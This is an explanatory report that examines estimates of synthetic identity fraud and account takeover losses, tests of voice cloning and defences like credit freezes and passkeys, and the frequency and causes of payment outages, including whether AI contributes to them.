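This delay makes the harm to children very hard to count. Javelin, a research firm, estimated that more than a million American children were victims of identity fraud of all kinds, not just synthetic identities, in 2017. In 2025 the FBI received only 181 identity theft complaints from people aged 17 or younger. Parents may have filed others under their own ages, and families who don't know that a credit file exists in their child's name can't report it.

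Much of the harm may still be to come. In June 2011 the Social Security Administration began assigning Social Security numbers at random, and the fraud-data company ID Analytics later estimated that nearly 40% of synthetic identities used a number of this kind. Some of those numbers belonged to nobody at the time, but children born since the change also have numbers of this kind, and the oldest of them won't turn 18 until mid-2029.

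### Why loss estimates differ so much

Estimates of what synthetic identities cost in the United States vary widely. For 2020, one company calculated that debts under these identities totaled $855 million, and another calculated that the identities had cost $20 billion.

The $20 billion estimate comes from FiVerity, which sells software for detecting synthetic identities and used data from its own fraud network. The company later raised its figure to $35 billion for 2023. The Boston Fed and the Federal Reserve's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Increases Synthetic Identity Fraud Threats* both repeat that figure, citing FiVerity and adding no measurement of their own.

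The $855 million comes from TransUnion, a large US credit bureau that also sells fraud detection. It looked for suspected synthetic identities among borrowers and added up what they owed on car loans, credit cards, store cards and personal loans in the third quarter of 2020. In a report that TransUnion sponsored, the research firm Aite Group estimated that businesses would lose $1.8 billion that year and $2.42 billion in 2023.

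Aite counted only unsecured credit, which leaves out car loans. Those made up about 64% of the balances that TransUnion found. If losses followed the same pattern, including car loans would raise Aite's figure for 2020 to about $4.9 billion:

$1.8 billion ÷ 0.364 ≈ $4.9 billion

That is still only a quarter of FiVerity's estimate. Some of the remaining gap may come from different views of how large a typical case is. FiVerity puts the average theft by a well-established synthetic identity at $90,000. Auriemma Group, a consultancy, estimated lenders' total losses at $6 billion in 2016, with an average unpaid balance of just over $15,000. Auriemma's figures imply about 400,000 cases, and FiVerity's about 220,000.

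Other estimates depend heavily on assumptions. *Synthetic identity fraud to hit $5B in two years*, from Biometric Update, describes a 2022 forecast by Socure, which sells identity checks. Socure assumed that between 1% and 3% of accounts were synthetic, and moving from the low end of that range to the high end could by itself triple the result.

| Estimate | Year | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
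| Auriemma Group | 2016 | $6 billion | Lenders' losses, without car lenders or merchants' store cards |
| TransUnion | 2020 | $855 million | Money that suspected synthetic identities owed |
| Aite Group | 2020 | $1.8 billion | Business losses on unsecured credit |
| FiVerity | 2020 | $20 billion | Losses estimated from the company's own network |
| FiVerity | 2023 | $35 billion | The company's later estimate of losses |
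| Socure | 2024 | $5 billion | A forecast from an assumed share of accounts |
| TransUnion's *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) | End of 2025 | $2.6 billion | Credit available to suspected synthetic identities |

The last figure measures lenders' exposure, not their losses. If Karen has a card with a $10,000 limit, the full limit counts, even if she owes nothing. Exposure rose from $2.0 billion at the end of 2021 to $3.1 billion at the end of 2024, then fell by 16% in 2025.

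TransUnion estimated that suspected synthetic identities could have borrowed $3.0 billion at the end of 2023. FiVerity's estimate that criminals stole $35 billion that year is almost 12 times as large, which is a reason to distrust it. FiVerity could still be right, because TransUnion covers only four kinds of credit, misses any identity it doesn't recognise as synthetic, and may no longer count accounts that criminals emptied earlier in the year.

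The Federal Reserve also cites reported losses of $6.2 billion in 2024 from new account fraud, a broader category that includes accounts opened with stolen as well as invented identities. The $35 billion figure for synthetic identity fraud is more than five times that total, even though it should be only a part of it. Either most synthetic identity losses are missing from the reports, or the $35 billion is much too high, or both.

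### How unpaid loans hide the fraud

When Karen stops paying, she looks to the lender much like a real customer who has lost her job, and it eventually writes off the debt. The Federal Reserve's *Miscategorization of Synthetic Identity Fraud* explains that such losses can look like bankruptcy, hardship or poor money management. The lender may not investigate whether Karen ever existed, because doing so costs money and it has little chance of recovering the debt.

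The mistake also helps the thief. If the lender records an ordinary bad debt, other lenders can't tell from Karen's file that she is invented. The thief may dispute the debt with the credit bureau, get it removed and use her again. The lender's fraud software also learns from records that wrongly describe Karen as a real customer who couldn't pay.

Industry experts often conclude that the published estimates must be too low. But a company that searches old debts for synthetic identities can also make the opposite mistake. Take 1,000 unpaid accounts, 50 of which belong to invented people. If the software finds 60% of the 50 but wrongly flags 10% of the 950 real borrowers, it reports 125 synthetic identities:

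0.60 × 50 + 0.10 × 950 = 125

That is two and a half times the true number, and 95 of the 125 are real people who couldn't pay. Companies that publish loss estimates rarely give these two error rates, and without them nobody can tell whether the totals are too high or too low.

Some borrowers also distort the records by claiming that a thief ran up debts that are their own. According to TransUnion, written-off debts that US consumers got removed from their credit records through disputes totaled $2.2 billion at the end of 2025, up from $923 million a year earlier. Some of these consumers were genuine victims, but nobody knows how many.

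### Account takeovers and identity theft reported to the FBI

Account takeover shows up more clearly in records, because customers tend to notice missing money. The FBI recorded about 4,700 complaints in 2025, with losses of $359.7 million, or about $76,500 per complaint. That is several times the average for all internet crime. But the FBI's November alert describes takeovers of businesses' accounts and payroll systems as well as personal accounts, so the average household victim may have lost far less.

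The alert reported losses of just over $262 million so far that year. The FBI's count of complaints later fell, while its loss figure grew by 37%. A few large cases late in the year could explain this, or analysts may have changed which complaints they included.

The FBI reports identity theft as a separate category, with 31,675 complaints and $185.8 million in losses. Only 460 of those complaints (1.5%) mentioned AI, and they accounted for $1.6 million (0.9%) of the losses. Both shares are lower than those for internet crime as a whole. The average loss was also lower in complaints that mentioned AI, at about $3,600 compared with $5,900 for all identity theft complaints.

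The $1.6 million and the $359.7 million describe different crimes, and the FBI's tables on AI have no row for account takeover. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show how large a role AI plays in account takeovers. The 460 complaints are also poor evidence of AI's role in identity theft, because someone who receives a bill for a card she never applied for cannot tell whether the thief used software to forge her driving licence.

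Companies see more of the attempts, but their figures can also mislead. TransUnion reports that account takeovers made up 3.14% of the suspected digital fraud its clients found worldwide in 2025, up from 2.3%, a 37% increase in share. The number of suspected takeovers rose by only 13%, so most of the increase in share came from a fall in other kinds of suspected fraud.

### Official warnings about AI

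On 13 November 2024, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) issued an alert about criminals using deepfakes against financial institutions (FinCEN, 2024). It was one of the first official warnings based on banks' own suspicious activity reports, which US banks must file when they suspect a customer is breaking the law. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2024), the reports described criminals using generative AI as a cheap way to get past identity checks and open accounts, which they then used to move money and commit further fraud.

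These reports are better evidence than a victim's impression of a phone call, because bank staff can re-examine the document or picture. They still record suspicion, though, and a bank that has just read about deepfakes may suspect more of them. They also omit every fake that the bank accepted. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FinCEN Warns of Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology to Circumvent Controls* (2024) explains that FinCEN has a legal duty to publish trends from such reports. Those trends don't measure the rate of fraud.

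Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, told a New York conference in April 2025 that deepfakes had "the potential to supercharge identity fraud" (Barr (2025), in *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity*). The same day, the Boston Fed wrote that generative AI was making synthetic identities harder to detect, but that there was no need to panic.

Later official statements are more definite. The Federal Reserve's *What Is Real?* states that AI-generated documents and faces can already pass the checks for opening an account. It also cites another report's claim that synthetic identity fraud grew eight-fold worldwide in 2025. Over the same year, US lenders' exposure to suspected synthetic identities fell by 16%.

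The two figures cover different places and probably count different things, so they don't strictly contradict each other. TransUnion suggests that criminals may be moving from lenders to less prepared targets, such as colleges, hospitals and government agencies. TransUnion may also have missed better fakes. But these explanations could explain almost any fall in the figures, and the simplest reading is that AI had not produced a surge in US lending fraud by the end of 2025.

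AI can also help banks detect fraud. The Boston Fed describes synthetic identities as shallow because they lack the old email addresses, phone numbers, utility bills and even fishing licences that real people accumulate. Software can look for such traces and flag applicants who have none. A new immigrant or an 18-year-old would also have few of them, so a strict check could turn away real people who most need a first account.

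### Document and face checks

Many banks now ask new customers to photograph an identity document and then take a selfie or short video. Software examines the document, compares the two faces and looks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera. As in the listening experiments, judging such a system requires knowing both the share of fakes it accepts and the share of genuine customers it rejects.

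The official warnings don't supply these figures. *What Is Real?* includes a small quiz on spotting AI-generated pictures of a house and an office, but no results from tests of banks' checks. The Boston Fed and the Federal Reserve's leaflet on generative AI describe what the technology can do, but not how often it succeeds.

Company statistics can't show how often deepfakes get past identity checks. TransUnion's clients suspected fraud in 3.8% of attempts to create an account from the United States in 2025. That figure leaves out fraud that nobody suspected, so a company whose system accepted every deepfake could report a very low rate. TransUnion warns that sophisticated fakes may go unnoticed until losses appear days or months later.

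Some AI-generated documents and faces probably get past identity checks, since banks have reported cases and the tools have improved. Without tests that publish both error rates, we can't know how many do, or how many more than skilled forgers managed before.

### Tests of voice login

Some banks have let customers prove their identity by voice. The customer records a phrase, and software compares it with her voice on later calls. In July 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had "fully defeated" this method, according to AP's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warns of AI voice fraud crisis in banking*. Jim Mortensen, a fraud adviser, said in American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* that people in the field had long known how to fool voice checks.

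An independent test partly supports this. In *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios*, Univaso and San Segundo (2025) tested a speaker recognition system used by forensic laboratories in Argentina with cloned voices. The system's equal error rate is its error rate at the setting where it wrongly separates recordings of the same person as often as it wrongly matches different people. This rate was 6% when the system compared real recordings with each other and 20% when it compared real recordings with clones.

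The 20% seems to come from a test in which the system tried to match each clone to the person it imitated. On that reading, the system matched about 80% of clones to that person, rather than stopping 80% of them. A forensic examiner who wants to know whose voice someone copied might be fairly pleased with that result, but it would be disastrous for a bank, which needs to reject the clones.

The test used only 12 speakers, so the percentages are rough. The system was also built for forensic work rather than banking. A bank could require a closer match, which would keep out more clones but lock out more customers with a cold or a bad phone line. The result supports the view that a voice alone is a weak login. The test didn't measure how often criminals get into accounts this way, and there is little public evidence on that.

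Banks could add a second program that looks for signs of cloning. Univaso and San Segundo trained one that was right about 98% of the time on recordings similar to those it had learned from. When they tested it on clones from other sources, it labeled 11 of 12 clones as fake, but it also labeled 11 of 12 real voices as fake.

A commercial detector did much better. It recognised all four genuine recordings of one Argentine man as genuine, and rated clones of his voice speaking new sentences as 86% likely to be fake, on average. But its scores fell sharply in some poor recording conditions. Calls to a bank often come from busy streets and over bad lines, so a detector that works in a quiet room may fail on these calls.

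Banks can assess calls without relying on the sound of a voice. TransUnion scores calls to US call centres using several risk signals, including the type of phone line. Calls from internet numbers not tied to a physical device made up 3.7% of the total in 2025, and 69% of them fell into the highest risk group. These scores estimate risk rather than confirm fraud, but even a perfect clone of a customer's voice wouldn't change the line the caller was using.

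### Is a voice unique enough to be a password?

Voice login gained some of its appeal because people compared voices to fingerprints. US federal law still lists a "voice print" as an example of "unique biometric data". In *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, Yang and colleagues argue that the evidence doesn't support the idea that each person has a stable and unique voiceprint, although software can use the information in voices to tell many people apart.

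High accuracy in a test can hide this difference. In 1962 Lawrence Kersta, who popularised the term voiceprint, reported identifying speakers correctly 99.65% of the time. He used recordings from the same period and a closed set of speakers, so the right person was always among the candidates. But someone who calls a bank may be a person it has never recorded. Yang and colleagues note that modern systems can become much less accurate when the recording conditions differ from those of the test.

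Uniqueness matters less, though, when a voice is used as a password. A system that wrongly accepted one stranger in 1,000 would be useless for finding one person among ten million, because about 10,000 people would match, but it might be adequate for stopping one thief from using his own voice to get into Ruth's account.

The main problem is that a voice isn't secret. Ruth exposes hers whenever she answers the phone or appears in a family video, and she can't change it after someone copies it. Even if every voice were unique, someone with a good copy would still get into the account. A bank can use a voice as one clue among several, but it shouldn't let anyone move money based on a voice alone.

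Barr seems to have taken a middle position. He warned that deepfakes could defeat banks' voice checks, yet included "voice analysis" among the more advanced methods banks should invest in, along with facial recognition and patterns of behaviour (American Banker's *Fed's Barr*). This makes sense if banks use voice analysis to flag possible fraud rather than to confirm a caller's identity.

### Freezing credit, for adults and children

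A credit freeze is the best-known protection against someone else borrowing in Ruth's name. It is free in the United States, but she has to request it from each of the three main credit bureaus and lift it when she wants to borrow.

The freeze does not protect Ruth's existing accounts from takeover. It may also fail to stop someone from opening an ordinary bank account in her name, since banks often check databases other than her credit file. She can't rely on it against Karen Doyle either, because the bureau may not connect Karen's file with Ruth's frozen one even though both have the same Social Security number.

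No trial appears to have measured how much fraud credit freezes prevent. Simply comparing people who freeze their credit with people who don't would be misleading, because many people freeze their credit only after a thief has used their details. They could suffer more fraud than others even if the freeze worked perfectly.

American parents can also freeze the credit of a child under 16. Most children don't have a credit record, so the bureau first creates one. This could help Mia more than an ordinary freeze helps Ruth, because the bureaus tend to trust the first person who appears under a Social Security number, and that person would be Mia. A thief might still get a separate file by using another name and birth date, and nobody seems to have tested how often that happens. But Mia is five and doesn't need a loan, so her parents lose little by freezing her credit.

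The best check for Karen's case is one that only the lender can make. With the applicant's consent, the lender can ask the Social Security Administration whether the name, birth date and Social Security number belong together. Karen's wouldn't match, however convincing her documents looked. This check wouldn't catch a thief who applied with all of Ruth's real details, which is what the freeze is for.

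### Passkeys, codes and alerts

A passkey replaces the password with a secret that Ruth's phone or computer stores and never shows her. When she logs in, she unlocks her device as usual, and it uses the secret to answer a challenge from the bank's website. The passkey works only with the real site's address, so a fake copy of the site gets nothing it can use. Ruth also has no password or code to read out to someone claiming to be from the bank.

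This makes a passkey the strongest of the common defences against the takeovers the FBI describes. It can still fail if the bank lets a caller reset the login by text message or by answering a few personal questions. It doesn't stop a criminal from opening new accounts in Ruth's name, or prevent a distress scam in which she logs in and sends the money herself. The case for passkeys in banking is based mainly on their design, because there is little public data comparing fraud losses among customers with and without them.

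An authenticator app is the next best choice. It generates a short code on Ruth's phone, usually a new one every 30 seconds, which she enters after her password. A criminal who has only bought her password can't get in. The app also protects her against SIM swapping, in which a criminal persuades the phone company to move her number to his phone so that he receives her text messages.

Switching from texted codes to an app solves only a small part of the problem, however. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025, with losses of $17.4 million, about a twentieth of the losses from account takeover. In the more common scheme, the customer gives the code away, and she can read out a code from an app as easily as one from a text. The FBI warns that extra login steps don't protect someone on a fake login page. That is true of codes, but a properly designed passkey would not work there.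 The FBI also suggests opening the bank's site from a saved bookmark, which helps with both codes and passkeys.

The effect of a second login step is better documented than that of a freeze, at least outside banking. Technology companies' records for email and office accounts suggest that it blocks most login attempts with a stolen password. They are weaker evidence of how well it protects a bank customer who is on the phone with a persuasive scammer.

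Account alerts tell Ruth after money has left her account or someone has changed her password. They can't prevent the first payment, but they may let the bank recall a transfer or block the next one. If she reports an unauthorised payment promptly, that also limits her share of the loss. Alerts on her existing accounts won't reveal a card that a thief has opened elsewhere, or one in Karen's name.

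No published trial seems to have measured how much money alerts save. Criminals also often begin a takeover with a fake alert about a suspicious purchase. Ruth should therefore check her account after any alert, but ignore the links and phone numbers in it and ring the number on the back of her card.

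## Payment outages: how often they happen and whether AI is a cause

Outage records are more complete than fraud records because customers notice within minutes when a bank's app stops working, and regulators often ask for an explanation. The records are good evidence of how often payments fail and why, but poor evidence about AI, because they weren't designed to record whether AI was involved.

### How often people cannot pay

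Some of the best public figures come from Australia, where the central bank expects large banks to report significant outages, including any that last more than 30 minutes. *The Reliability of Retail Payment Services* (2024), an article by central bank staff, covers July 2021 to March 2024. The yearly downtime below is calculated from its availability figures.

| Service | Average availability | Unplanned downtime per year | Median length of an outage |
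|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting card payments | 99.98% | 1.8 hours | 1 hour 55 minutes |
| Making card payments | 99.97% | 2.6 hours | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| Cash machines | 99.91% | 7.9 hours | 2 hours 6 minutes |
| Online banking | 99.82% | 15.8 hours | 1 hour 26 minutes |
| Fast bank transfers | 99.81% | 16.6 hours | 2 hours 10 minutes |

Planned maintenance also stopped online banking for almost nine hours a quarter, or about 35 hours a year, which is more than twice the unplanned downtime. Banks can at least announce maintenance and schedule it for the night.

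A card payment needs both the customer's bank and the shop's bank to be working. If Ruth Talbot, the invented grandmother, made 300 card payments a year and the Australian averages applied to her, she would have one refused because of an outage about every seven years:

300 × (0.0003 + 0.0002) = 0.15 refused payments a year

This is only a rough guide. The Australian data leave out some local outages, such as those that follow a flood, but they also include outages that affect only some of a bank's customers. A few banks had far more trouble than the rest, so Ruth's choice of bank could matter more than the average. The number of outages fell over the period, but their total length did not.

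British figures sound much worse, but they combine outages at nine banks and building societies. According to data the House of Commons Treasury Committee published in March 2025, these firms had 158 incidents between January 2023 and February 2025, lasting at least 803 hours in total. BBC's *Banks to pay customers millions after month's worth of IT outages* describes this as the equivalent of 33 days. The average was about 89 hours per firm and five hours per incident.

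Even 89 hours overstates how long customers had no way to pay. If each incident had shut down the whole bank, the banks would have been unavailable about 0.5% of the time. According to ICAEW, a British accountants' body, the banks' own figures put downtime below 0.03%. Most of the gap probably arises because an incident may stop one service, such as transfers, while cards and cash machines keep working.

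Barclays' record supports this. In a letter to the committee, Barclays (2025) listed 15 incidents that affected customers for 93 hours in total. Only three involved debit cards, for less than 12 hours combined. The total also depends on which incidents count. In a later letter, Maru (2025), the bank's UK chief executive, classed only nine incidents, totalling 59 hours, as major, and said this was more consistent with other banks' answers.

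The committee's totals leave out Barclays' most serious outage, which began on 31 January 2025, a payday for many people. A software problem slowed the mainframe computer that runs the bank's accounts. Only 5% of login attempts failed that day, but 56% of the online payments customers attempted after logging in failed. Debit cards kept working in shops and at cash machines, with short interruptions. Maru later reported that the outage had affected 12% of retail and business customers.

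For a few customers, the disruption was much more than an inconvenience. Emily McAllister couldn't complete her house move, and she and her daughter spent two nights with her sister and one in a hotel. Barclays expected to pay customers between £5 million and £7.5 million for the January outage. The BBC gave a possible total of £12.5 million, which included the bank's estimate of up to £5 million for earlier outages. Maru revised the estimate for the earlier outages to about £102,000 after checking the records, so the total should be no more than about £7.6 million.

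Financial firms in the European Union reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, according to the *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) by the ESAs, the EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and markets. Almost 60% of the incidents affected fewer than 1,000 clients or none, and only 30 affected more than a million transactions. There were fewer separate events than reports, because each firm affected by a shared failure must file its own report, and one fault at a supplier to small banks can produce dozens of them.

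Individual outages can still last a long time. Lithuania's central bank received reports of ten major incidents between April and June 2026, according to Lrytas' *Lietuvoje veikiančiuose bankuose* (2026). They lasted from a few hours to almost a day and affected between a few hundred and nearly 100,000 customers. None was connected to cybercrime.

### Ordinary faults, changes and suppliers

Regulators classify causes differently, but suppliers and other outside companies (third parties) account for a large share of incidents in all the records that identify third-party causes.

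| Record | Period | Incidents or outages | From third parties | From attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESAs | 2025 | 3,383 | 29% | 10% |
| Reserve Bank of Australia | July 2021 to March 2024 | 1,085 | 41% | Counted with technology faults |
| Barclays | January 2023 to January 2025 | 33 | 21% | Not among the main causes |
| Lithuania's central bank | April to June 2026 | 10 | Not given | None |

The British regulator's figures are similar. Firms reported 5,313 operational incidents to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) from 2021 to mid-2026, and 1,421 of them (27%) involved third parties, according to the FCA's *Information on third-party and cloud service incidents* (2026). Of the third-party incidents, 391 were caused by attacks and 64 involved a cloud provider. These figures cover all kinds of financial firm, so many of the incidents would not have stopped anyone from making a payment.

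Changes to software and equipment are another common cause. They led to 12 of the 33 incidents at Barclays and 19% of the Australian outages. In Australia, incidents that banks discovered on a Monday took the longest to fix, and the central bank's staff link this to the habit of making changes at the weekend.

Failing to make a change can also cause an outage. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Payments Settlements Outage* (2026) describes an outage caused by an expired digital certificate, a file that lets one computer prove its identity to another. The central bank had obtained a replacement eight months earlier but had not installed it. On 27 January 2026, one of its systems stopped passing on some payment files, including files for wages and bills.

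Staff received the first alerts at 9:45 and confirmed the cause at 11:30. They had tested the replacement on a copy of the system by 14:13, and they installed it at 16:15. The files began to move again at 16:38, after nearly seven hours. The effects on households were probably limited, because most banks exchange such files directly, and settlement of Mastercard and eftpos card payments continued as normal. But some banks spent more than two days working out which files had arrived.

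Equipment failures also cause payment outages. On 27 February 2025, the system that euro area banks use to pay one another was down for about ten hours after a storage component failed. The ESAs report that some salaries and pensions arrived late as a result.

Failures like these can affect several banks at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers running Microsoft Windows. ICAEW uses this incident to illustrate how much financial firms depend on a few suppliers, but gives no figure for failed payments. In October 2026, customers of Barclays, Bank of Scotland, HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut were among those who reported problems during an outage at Google's cloud service (King, 2026, *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks*).

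Customer reports are a weaker source. PYMNTS's *UK Banking Customers Face Transfer and Payment Glitches* (2026) describes complaints from customers of British banks and banking apps on 27 July 2026. Such complaints quickly show that something is wrong, but not how many payments failed or why. From March 2027, British payment firms will have to tell the FCA how many customers and transactions an incident affected, according to TLT's *New operational incident reporting rules for payment service providers*. That should make it much easier to distinguish minor incidents from serious outages.

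### The power cut in Spain and Portugal

The electricity failed across mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. Power returned to some areas in the late afternoon and to others only the next morning. *The impact of the 28 April 2025 blackout on Spain's payment systems* (Cremades, Esandi and Pérez, 2025), by economists at Spain's central bank, compares card use that day with 7 April, an ordinary Monday. The number of card transactions was about 55% lower on the day of the blackout.

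BBVA Research's *The blackout in real time* (2025) reports a smaller fall, with card spending by BBVA customers in the affected areas 41 percentage points below that of ordinary Mondays in April 2024. Spending was also 7 points lower in places that kept their power, such as the Canary and Balearic Islands, so perhaps 34 points of the fall in the affected areas came from the power cut. The central bank's 55% figure isn't directly comparable because it covers transactions at all banks and uses a different reference day.

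Neither figure measures how many people tried to pay and couldn't. Many restaurants closed, shops couldn't weigh food or print invoices, and some customers stayed at home. The banks' central systems had backup power and kept running. But mobile and internet connections were down, in some places until two hours after the electricity came back, so customers couldn't reach banking apps that were still working. Payments through Bizum, a Spanish service for sending money by phone, fell by more than 75%.

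Payments at small shops fell by over 80% at the worst point, while large retailers processed almost as many as usual in the early afternoon. Large retailers were more likely to have generators, and some accepted cards offline. In an offline payment, the terminal uses the chip to check that the card is genuine and the PIN is correct, without contacting the bank. This works only if the bank that issued the card has allowed it, and only up to a preset limit.

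Official accounts differ on why card terminals failed during the blackout. The ESAs report that terminals ran out of battery or lost their connection. Cremades and colleagues doubt that batteries were a major problem, because a terminal typically lasts about 24 hours in average use, longer than the blackout. Their view seems more likely to be right for most shops, though some terminals must have been low on charge when the power failed.

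Fewer than 4% of cash machines had backup power, and even those needed a working connection, so people who wanted to pay in cash had to have it already.

None of this required AI, and a household that lost power, phone signal and access to local shops that afternoon would have had the same problem whatever caused the blackout.

### A week of outages in November 2026

A run of failures between 11 and 17 November 2026 led many people to suspect a common cause, and some to suspect AI. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists the main ones. Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed on 11 November. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. United Airlines, Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National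 Security Agency also had trouble.

Only one of these failures was a payment outage. On 16 November a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed transactions for its customers and for other people sending money to related accounts. The bank fixed the problem, and the reporters don't say how many payments were delayed.

The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or caused by an attack, and the companies said they had found no evidence of either. A separate cyberattack breached an unclassified CIA system, but it involved publicly available intelligence and had nothing to do with payments.

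Those denials came within days, and an investigation could still contradict them. But outages can cluster without a common cause. Financial firms in the EU alone reported an average of 282 major incidents a month in 2025, or about nine a day, and most never became international news. After several well-known companies have outages in the same week, journalists and customers pay more attention to the next one.

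AI could in principle cause a payment outage by helping an attacker, by finding flaws that companies then rush to fix, or by making a faulty change itself. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

### Attacks that use AI

Attackers can stop payments without AI. In a distributed denial-of-service attack, for example, they flood a bank's website with traffic from many devices until real customers can't get through. Such attacks made up a third of the cybersecurity incidents in the EU's 2025 figures, or about 3% of all major incidents. Another 31% of the cybersecurity incidents involved stealing or altering data, including identity theft, which can do great harm without interrupting payments.

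Official warnings about AI-assisted cyberattacks became much more urgent in late 2026. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*.

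These warnings are about attacks, most of which don't stop anyone from paying. None of the outage records described here links a payment failure to an attacker who used AI, but this is weak reassurance. The EU figures end in December 2025 and the Lithuanian ones in June 2026, before the rise that the British centre describes. Investigators may also be unable to tell whether an attacker used a model, since the malicious traffic looks the same at the bank's end either way.

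Attacks that flood a website with traffic make up a small share of major incidents in the EU. If AI tripled the number of these attacks and nothing else changed, the total number of major incidents would rise by about 7%. The effect on households could be larger if AI also helped attackers reach the systems that hold account balances, because restoring those systems safely takes much longer than waiting for a flood of traffic to stop.

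The ESAs take the low share of cybersecurity incidents in 2025 as a sign that banks' defences were generally effective, but add that firms must keep up with attackers' possible use of highly capable AI tools. Both points seem reasonable, because the 2025 record is evidence only of how well defences worked against that year's attackers.

### Repairing flaws in a hurry

AI can also lead to an outage when defenders use it to find a flaw in widely used software. The software's maker publishes a repair (a patch), and thousands of companies rush to install it. Some of their systems then fail to restart or stop working with other programs.

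At least one official has blamed an outage on repairs to software flaws that AI helped to find, though the outage was not at a bank. The flaws were serious ones in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's outage on the recent repairs, after which some systems did "not come back up" as expected. The NSA said only that its network had gone offline during scheduled routine maintenance. According to Grantham-Philips and colleagues, the repairs also caused some other limited outages and delays.

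Hurried patching remains a plausible cause of payment outages, but there is no documented case. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug and did not connect it with a security fix. The Microsoft failure is also weak evidence, because the defect was in a network fix that the company had begun installing over the summer, and Microsoft has not said what the fix was for.

It is more plausible than most warnings about AI because changes already cause so many outages. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 changes a year and one in 200 causes an outage, which gives five outages. If AI-found flaws then force it to make 300 extra changes, and the hurry doubles the risk of each, the bank should expect three more:

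1,000 × 0.005 + 300 × 0.01 = 8 outages a year

These numbers are invented, but the result doesn't depend on AI writing any bad code or on any attacker getting in.

Delaying a security patch is also risky. Google has reported that criminals use language models to analyze patches and find the flaws they fix, so a bank that waits may be leaving a known flaw unfixed. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is better at exploiting bugs than at creating patches for them. If he is right, defenders will have more patches to install without equally good help in making them safe.

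The Australian certificate failure shows how caution can prolong an outage. Staff knew the cause by 11:30, but planning and testing the repair and waiting for a maintenance window took almost five more hours, during which wages and bill payments were delayed. If they had installed the certificate immediately, they might have restored the service by lunchtime, or they might have damaged the systems that were still working. A bank with an urgent security flaw faces the same choice, with the added risk that an attacker may exploit the flaw before it is fixed.

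### Faulty changes written or made by AI

Payments could stop if a programmer used AI to write a change that contained a mistake, or if a company let an AI agent change a live system on its own. Microsoft said that its November outage did not stem from "AI / agents", while the other companies in the cluster gave the Associated Press no further details.

Official records can't show how often AI causes payment outages because they have no category for it. EU firms classify the cause of an incident as malicious actions, process failure, system failure, human error or external events. If a bank installed faulty code that a model had written, it could reasonably report a system failure, a process failure, or human error by the person who approved the code. The Australian categories have the same limitation. When asked how many cloud incidents involved AI services, the FCA replied that it doesn't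 record information in that much detail.

So the absence of AI from these records doesn't show that AI-written changes are safe, and it doesn't support blaming AI for a particular outage either. A person or a model could have made any of the ordinary-looking mistakes on Barclays' list, which includes a mobile app error connected with the end of the tax year, a database change that locked customers out, and a fee that some customers paid twice.

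To measure how much AI contributes to outages, a bank would have to record which changes to its systems an AI model wrote or carried out, and how many of those changes and of the others failed. Comparing the failure rates could still mislead. If programmers give AI the easy changes, its failure rate will look low. If they use it to make far more changes than before, the number of outages could rise even though each change is safer.

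Raj Rajarajan, a security researcher at City St George's, University of London, expects more outages as companies adopt AI, and points out that much of today's infrastructure wasn't built for the computing that large AI services need. British banks have already told the Treasury Committee that insufficient capacity is one cause of their outages. But Rajarajan was making a forecast, and he did not tie it to any payment outage.

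### Two cards that fail together

Ruth can prepare for a card failure by keeping another way to pay that is unlikely to fail at the same time, even if she doesn't know what caused the failure.

Suppose her usual card fails 0.1% of the time, which is worse than the Australian average. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so she can't use it for about 8.8 of them:

0.001 × 8,760 ≈ 8.8 hours

If she gets a second card that fails just as often but for completely unrelated reasons, both will be out of action for only about half a minute a year:

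0.001 × 0.001 × 8,760 ≈ 0.0088 hours ≈ 32 seconds

Now suppose that half of each card's failures have a cause that stops both, such as a fault at a company that serves both banks. The shared failures alone last more than four hours a year:

0.0005 × 8,760 ≈ 4.4 hours

The two cards' separate failures overlap for only about eight more seconds. Ruth would therefore gain almost nothing from a second card that never failed independently of the first. But if the second card shared only a tenth of the first card's failures instead of half, her time without either card would fall from over four hours to about 53 minutes.

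### Choosing a spare way to pay

The most useful second card comes from a different bank and runs on a different network (a Mastercard as well as a Visa, for example). It should still work if Ruth's usual bank or its card network fails, as long as she keeps some money in the account or has credit available on the card.

A second account would also have helped a Barclays customer who needed to make a transfer on 31 January 2025. But the same outage can affect both accounts. The Google Cloud outage affected customers of several banks, and some brands, such as Lloyds and Bank of Scotland, belong to the same group. Customers usually can't find out which suppliers their banks share.

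Neither card works if the shop has no power or connection and can't accept payments offline. Ruth should carry the plastic card and remember its PIN in case of an outage. *Keep calm and carry cash*, a study for the European Central Bank (ECB), reports that phone payments were widely unavailable during the blackout (Faella and Zamora-Pérez, 2025). She otherwise has little control over offline payment, which depends on the shop's equipment and her bank's settings.

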